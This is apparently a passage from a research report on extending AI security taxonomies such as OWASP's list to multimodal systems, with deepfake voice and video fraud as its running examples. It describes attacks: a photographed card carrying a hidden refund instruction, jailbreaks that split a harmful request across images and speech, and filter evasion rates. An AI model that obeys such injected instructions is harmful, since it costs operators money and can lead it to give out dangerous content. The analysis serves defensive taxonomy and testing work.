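Even a perfect expert review might not have flagged the $25 million video call, because a recording could show what looked like several colleagues calmly discussing a payment, with no blood, nudity or slurs. The call was harmful because the people on the screen weren't actually on the call and hadn't agreed to appear.

Jiang and colleagues sort their attacks into violence, sexual content, illegal activities, hate and politically sensitive content, with no category for likeness, impersonation, copyright or provenance. A request that mentions fraud might count as an illegal activity, but scammers don't need to mention it. The experts judged each clip by what it showed, which is sensible for violence but doesn't work for consent.

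Lee and colleagues test forgery in text and still pictures, and the right of publicity in still pictures only. They don't test audio or video. ConceptGuard accepts text and pictures as input, but not recordings. A developer whose product copies voices could run all three benchmarks and learn almost nothing about whether a stranger can use it to impersonate someone's grandson.

Better detection of harmful scenes won't close this gap. ConceptGuard's method depends on concepts that a picture or sentence can express, and a photograph of the cashier doesn't show whether she agreed. An operator has to get that information elsewhere, for example by asking the person to record a sentence confirming permission.

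### Is this application security?

Some security teams will object that policing generated media is not their job. A user who makes a deepfake has a valid account and is using the product as designed. Deciding which pictures are acceptable takes lawyers and moderators, and a list of ten risks would soon become useless if it had to include every harmful use of software. These teams would leave sexual deepfakes to content policy and fraud to criminal law.

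Chang and colleagues' definitions give the objection some support. They define AI security as protecting AI systems from unauthorized use, attacks on availability and loss of integrity, and ensuring accountability. For them, AI safety is about systems that behave ethically and in line with human values. The cashier's video is mainly a safety failure under these definitions. Chang and colleagues still put both in one framework, because an attacker may use a security technique, such as a jailbreak, to get harmful content.

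The best reply is that the operator, unlike the victim, controls the generator. The cashier can't stop someone from uploading her photograph to a service she has never heard of. The operator can refuse pictures of real people without proof of permission, keep records that help identify an abuser, and close the abuser's account. These are familiar security measures, whichever department sets the policy. OWASP's list also includes Misinformation, which needs no attacker, so its scope is less strict than the objection assumes.

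A narrow security list is reasonable, but the operator of a generator can't treat it as a complete list of the harms it has to prevent. Someone has to be responsible for the cashier's case even if OWASP never lists it.

This reply fails when a scammer runs an open model, such as LTX-2, MiniMax-H3 or daVinci-MagiHuman, on their own machine. The scammer is then also the operator, so a rule about permission protects nobody. The original developer can still make some material harder to generate, but beyond that the victim has to depend on the law and on checks by the recipient, such as a finance worker who hangs up and calls the colleague back.

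The EU is banning some of these harms by law rather than leaving them to voluntary policy. Bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material apply from December 2, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Neither ban covers the use of a cloned voice to ask for money. A shop that offers its video tool in the EU will need to find out before the bans apply whether the tool can make the video of the cashier, but no entry in OWASP's list would prompt it to check.

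## How should a taxonomy be extended to multimodal systems?

OWASP could add an entry to cover the cashier's video, but a list with a separate entry for every combination of media would be too long to use. Text, images, audio and video can reach a system in 15 combinations: 4 alone, 6 pairs, 4 sets of three, and all four together. If the system can answer each of these in any one of the four media, there are 15 × 4 = 60 pairings of input and output, before counting the risks within each. Outputs can also be combined, as pictures and sound are in a narrated video, which raises the total to 15 × 15 = 225 pairings.

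The people who maintain a taxonomy have at least four ways to deal with this:

| Design | Scheme that uses or approaches it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Widen existing definitions | OWASP's 2026 list, for prompt injection | No new entries, but one label covers all 15 input combinations |
| Add categories for media | Cisco's framework, by Chang and colleagues | 9 subtechniques so far, and 60 entries if every pairing gets one |
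| Keep a separate taxonomy for each output medium | UniSAFE, by Lee and colleagues | 36 subcategories for images and text, and perhaps 72 with audio and video |
| Record the medium as a facet, beside the risk | Multi2AV-Safety, by Jiang and colleagues, in part | 8 labels for all 60 pairings, but more decisions for each record |

### Widening a definition

OWASP kept its list at ten entries in 2026 and widened several of them, including Prompt Injection. Mend.io supports this consolidation because it considers anything that reaches the context window untrusted, "whatever format it arrived in".

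That argument works for the photographed card with the $900 instruction. The shop can keep using its existing prompt injection records, and no other risk has to be removed from the list to make room.

But a single label hides differences between media. Suppose the shop's filter lets through 1 percent of written attacks and every spoken one. If a tester sends 190 emails and 10 voice messages, about 12 of the 200 attacks succeed, or 6 percent. With 100 of each, 101 succeed, or about 50 percent. A report that gives only the total for Prompt Injection would make the same application look either fairly safe or badly broken, depending on the mix of media tested.

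A wider definition also makes incident counts harder to compare across years. If a company counts more prompt injections under the 2026 definition than under the 2025 one, some of the increase may come from cases it used to file under other categories.

Widening Prompt Injection can't cover the cashier's video, however, because the user didn't need to trick the model.

### Adding categories for media

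Giving an attack its own category makes testers less likely to overlook it. A tester whose checklist includes Cisco's Audio Command Injection is more likely to try a voice message than one whose checklist has only Prompt Injection.

A medium can accompany many kinds of attack, and each kind would need its own set of entries. The appendix by Chang and colleagues already has this problem with other attributes. It lists obfuscation separately under direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and jailbreaks, and does the same for attacks that involve several agents. None of its five jailbreak entries specifies a medium, so a tester who hides a forbidden request in a picture has to classify the attack as either an obfuscated jailbreak or Image-Text Injection, which belongs to another objective.

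A taxonomy would need nine entries to list each of these three techniques separately for images, audio and video. It would need 42 entries to list each technique for all 14 input combinations that include something other than text.

The length of this design could plausibly make people apply it less consistently, but overlap between categories probably matters more. Clerks can sort letters into 50 American states more reliably than into five degrees of urgency, because each letter has only one destination. Cisco's media entries are more like the degrees of urgency, because a request split between an email and a photo fits two entries.

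### A separate taxonomy for each output

Lee and colleagues divide their image categories into 15 subcategories and their text categories into 21, which lets the rules suit each medium. For example, a rule about nudity in pictures can describe what a reviewer should look for, which would make little sense for an essay.

Six categories appear in both taxonomies, so maintainers have to keep two versions of each consistent. If audio and video each needed about 18 subcategories, the current average per taxonomy, the total would rise from 36 to 72. A narrated video would also need checking against both the audio and video taxonomies, and neither would necessarily cover harm that comes from the picture and sound together.

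In UniSAFE, Lee and colleagues describe inputs more compactly, giving each single-step task four numbers: input images, input texts, output images and output texts. Merging two images according to a written instruction, for example, is (2, 1, 1, 0). For each harmful target, the type of input varies across tasks while the harm category stays the same.

### Recording the medium as a facet

A facet is an independent attribute that people record alongside the main category. *Exploratory Unstructured Data Analysis* (2026) notes that libraries have long used faceted classification. A librarian can record a book's subject as cooking, its language as French and its format as audio, without needing a category for French audiobooks about cooking. *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025) explains that a hierarchy generally forms a tree, while each facet is a simple list.

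The shop could record the kettle photograph like this:

- Risk: Prompt Injection
- Component: input channel
- Input: text and image
- Output: text

Four input labels and four output labels are enough to describe all 60 pairings, and even all 225. If the shop's suppliers add a fifth medium, such as temperature sensor readings, the number of pairings rises from 60 to 155 (31 × 5), but the scheme needs only two more labels.

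Several publications argue for something similar, mostly to separate causes from harms. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) criticizes the MIT AI Risk Repository because one of its domains, AI system safety, failures and limitations, can also be a cause. It proposes one taxonomy for harms and a separate set of dimensions for the sources of risk. OWASP's list would benefit from the same separation, since it mixes routes, outcomes and design faults.

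*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) argues that AI changes too quickly for fixed categories. One of its precedents is psychiatric diagnosis, where specialists combined categories with dimensions to handle cases that depend on context. The analogy is reasonable, but it doesn't show that security teams would label incidents better this way. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) makes the more modest point that several taxonomies may be useful together because they address different aspects of an incident.

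Researchers already use facets on a large scale. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents in the news, gives each incident one of four risk levels, one or more of 25 subdomains, and one of two values for each of three facets: who caused it, whether they meant to, and whether it happened before deployment. Those 35 values can describe 4 × 25 × 8 = 800 kinds of incident, even if each incident gets only one subdomain.

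Studies of attacks come closer than these examples to treating the medium as the main attribute. Kiribuchi and colleagues sort attacks by technical method alone, to avoid the repeated entries they found in NIST's taxonomy. They list the medium, the type of model and the attacker's capabilities separately. Jiang and colleagues record the input media, the kind of harm, how the attacker expresses the request, and which inputs are harmful on their own.

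This extra detail can expose a weakness that harm categories alone would hide. GuardReasoner-Omni, one of the filters they tested, caught 86 percent of requests with an openly stated harmful aim, but only 50 to 52 percent when the attacker used a jailbreak, altered the input to mislead the model, or divided the event into harmless-looking steps. A developer who saw only the results for violence or hate would not know which kind of request to work on.

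A drawback of facets is that each record requires several decisions, and people can disagree on any of them. If two people agree 90 percent of the time on each of four facets, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on the whole record only about 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴).

The information needed to classify a risk may also be missing. In *The AI risk repository* (2024), MIT researchers had enough detail to code the causes of 1,480 of 1,725 risks, leaving 14 percent uncoded. A facet for components would probably go uncoded more often in news reports, because a journalist who describes a cloned voice rarely knows how the software works. The scheme therefore needs an "unknown" label so that people don't guess.

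### Will the medium still matter?

If newer models process text, images and audio together, recording the medium might become pointless. Chang and colleagues suggest that research into how models represent concepts may eventually lead to detection methods that work in any medium.

Jiang and colleagues' results suggest this hasn't happened yet, since Seedance accepts all four media but was much more vulnerable to some combinations than others.

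The medium also affects how people can be deceived, however the generator processes its inputs. A grandmother on the telephone, for example, can be fooled by a generated voice that sounds familiar but not by a picture.

If the medium stops mattering, maintainers can drop a facet without renaming or renumbering any risk. Removing nine categories would be harder because old records and crosswalks would still refer to them.

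### Sixty pairings still need tests

Facets reduce the number of categories, but a system can still fail in as many ways. For example, a filter that works on a photograph may fail when the photograph comes with a voice message, even if both cases have the same risk label.

Trying 30 attacks on each of the 60 pairings would take 1,800 attacks. Even if the application blocked all 30 attacks on one pairing, the true success rate for that pairing could still be nearly 10 percent. Jiang and colleagues used an average of about 1,000 attacks for each of their 11 input combinations, with only one kind of output. Testing 60 pairings as thoroughly would take about 60,000 attacks. Even their benchmark has only 25 attacks in some groups, such as those that divide an event into steps across three media, and a success rate measured on 25 attacks can easily be off by 20 percentage points.

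Most products need far fewer tests because they don't accept or produce everything. If the refund assistant accepts text, photographs and voice messages and replies only in writing, it has seven pairings of input combination and output. The shop could test each lightly, then add more attacks where a successful one would do the most harm or where the first results look bad. It should include the combination of all three inputs, since adding a third or fourth input changed the results for Seedance.

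### When does a risk need a new category?

The following test is this report's own proposal and does not come from any of the published schemes. A new risk belongs under an existing entry if both have the same cause and harm the same party, and the same control works against both. If no entry matches on all three points, the risk needs its own category.

When a taxonomy groups incidents by cause, the categories depend on how broadly it describes each cause. A description as broad as "the model did something bad" would put every incident in one category, while one as narrow as "the model obeyed instructions on a white card beside a kettle" would give every incident its own. Causes are best described at the level where a developer would fix them.

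A photograph with a hidden instruction belongs under Prompt Injection, with "image" recorded as the input. The cause is that the model follows an instruction in content it should only read, as it does with white text in an email. The shop loses the money in both cases, and a $50 limit on refunds prevents the $900 loss in both. The photograph does need a different input filter, which could count as a different control, but since the refund limit already works for both, it needs new test cases rather than a new category.

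A harmful request split between a picture and speech is harder to classify, but it still belongs under Prompt Injection. Suppose a user uploads a picture of the name of an explosive and asks aloud how to make "the thing in the picture". Someone could split the same request between two typed messages, so the cause isn't new. Infosecurity Magazine's summary of OWASP's entry on prompt injection includes harmful content among the results, and the explosive endangers the same people either way. Checking each input separately will miss the request, but checking the written reply can still catch the recipe.

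It would be useful for a taxonomy to record when two inputs are harmful together but not alone. Jiang and colleagues do this with a separate attribute called "composed harm". A developer can then see whether a filter needs to examine the inputs together.

OWASP's list needs a new category for cloning a real person's voice. The application does what its user asks, so nobody has fooled the model or broken into anything. The people harmed are the person whose voice is cloned and anyone the recording deceives. As with the $25 million video call, the closest existing entry is Misinformation, but its remedies involve checking facts, while the operator needs proof that the person gave permission.

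A category for voice cloning can also cover videos that copy someone's face without permission, because they have the same kind of cause, injure the same kinds of people and need the same proof of permission. It should therefore have a broader name than Voice Cloning, such as Unauthorized Likeness, with the medium as a facet.

A security team that leaves such cases to content policy can put the category there instead.

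### A photograph, a voice and a video

Suppose the shop's video tool takes a photograph and a voice sample and returns a narrated video. A language model writes a script from the photograph, a voice generator reads the script in the sampled voice, and a video generator animates the photograph. The next table lists eight risks under the facet design, with the closest OWASP entry in the last column.

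| No. | Risk | Component | Media | Injured party | Control | Evidence | OWASP entry (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sign in the photograph makes the model advertise a scam | Script-writing model | Image in, audio out | Viewers and the shop | Check the script before the voice generator reads it | Laboratory tests of image attacks | Prompt Injection |
| 2 | The script gives dangerous advice about a kettle | Script-writing model | Image in, audio out | Viewers | Compare the script with the manual | Incident records of wrong answers | Misinformation |
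| 3 | A stranger downloads customers' voice samples | File storage | Audio in | The speakers | Access rules and early deletion | Advisories about leaks of other data | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| 4 | Somebody orders thousands of long videos | Video generator | Image and audio in, video out | The shop | Limits on length and spending | Advisories about other LLM software | Unbounded Consumption |
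| 5 | A user clones a voice without permission | Voice generator | Audio in, audio out | The speaker and anyone deceived | Proof of permission | News reports of real cases | None |
| 6 | A user makes a sexual video of the person in the photograph | Video generator | Image in, video out | The person shown | Proof of permission and a check of the video | News reports of real cases | None |
| 7 | A harmless photograph and recording together produce a fake massacre | Video generator | Image and audio in, video out | The people shown and anyone deceived | A joint check of the inputs and a check of the video | Benchmark tests | None, unless the user got around a rule |
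| 8 | The video copies a studio's cartoon character | Video generator | Image in, video out | The studio | Comparison with protected characters | News reports about other media | None |

The OWASP list would leave out rows 5 to 8. That is half of this table, but the fraction depends on which risks the table includes, so it doesn't measure OWASP's coverage. In all four rows, generated video or voice harms people even though nobody has attacked the application.

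The list would also lose information from the first four rows. An engineer who sees only "Prompt Injection" may test the tool's text fields and never upload a photograph of a sign.

Using the facets, the engineer responsible for the voice generator can filter the table by component and find row 5. A lawyer can look for rows in which the injured party isn't a customer. A tester with a set of photographs can find the six rows with an image as input.

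Other schemes already include some of these columns. In *GUARD-D-LLM*, Narayanan and Vishwakarma (2024) looked at 30 risks and 95 sub-risks from three angles: process, component and use. Their eight components include data, integrations and the human who supervises the system. They describe this as another way to present known risks rather than a new taxonomy, which also describes most of the table above. According to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) links each harm to the AI system and whoever was harmed.

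Row 7 could be called speculative because its evidence comes from a benchmark rather than a real attack. This is a good reason to leave it out of a ranked list of ten, where it would displace a better-documented risk. In a taxonomy it takes up only one row, and readers can see from the evidence column that they shouldn't treat it like row 5. Waiting for an incident would also be risky, since many incidents never reach a public database.

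### Testing the extension

Before adopting an extended taxonomy, its maintainers should test whether two people can apply it the same way. They could have both people independently label the same 200 records, once with the old taxonomy and once with the new one. The sample needs enough records with images, audio and video, or most of the agreement will be on records where the new labels plainly don't apply.

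The maintainers should report agreement for each facet separately. Agreement on 66 percent of whole records could result from 90 percent agreement on each of four facets, or from 97 percent on three of them and 72 percent on the component facet. In the second case, the maintainers can rewrite only the component definitions.

If an AI model will do the labeling, it should be tested separately from human labelers. The three experts who rated videos for Jiang and colleagues agreed unanimously on 96 percent of them, while three AI judges did so on only 62 percent. Both groups were judging harm rather than choosing risk categories, but the gap shows that high agreement among people doesn't guarantee the same among models.

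High agreement on labels doesn't show that a taxonomy is useful, because a taxonomy with a single category called "AI problem" would get perfect agreement. The maintainers also need to test the categories on incidents they didn't use to write them. For example, they could finish the definitions using records up to the end of 2025, then label records from 2026 without changing the definitions, and count how many fit no category and how many fit several equally well.

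About 17 of the 100 advisories in the advisory study seemed to fit none of OWASP's 2025 categories, which provides a rough baseline. If a new scheme left only 8 of another 100 uncategorized, the improvement could still be due to chance because the samples are different. Labeling the same new records under both schemes would be a fairer comparison, since neither would be tested on an easier set.

The new records should include news reports as well as advisories. Advisories alone would contain almost nothing about rows 5 to 8, so a scheme could do well on them and still have no category for a cloned voice.

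For each new incident, the maintainers should also ask whether the control listed beside its category would have prevented the harm. A voice scam filed under Misinformation would fail this check, even if both annotators agreed on the label.
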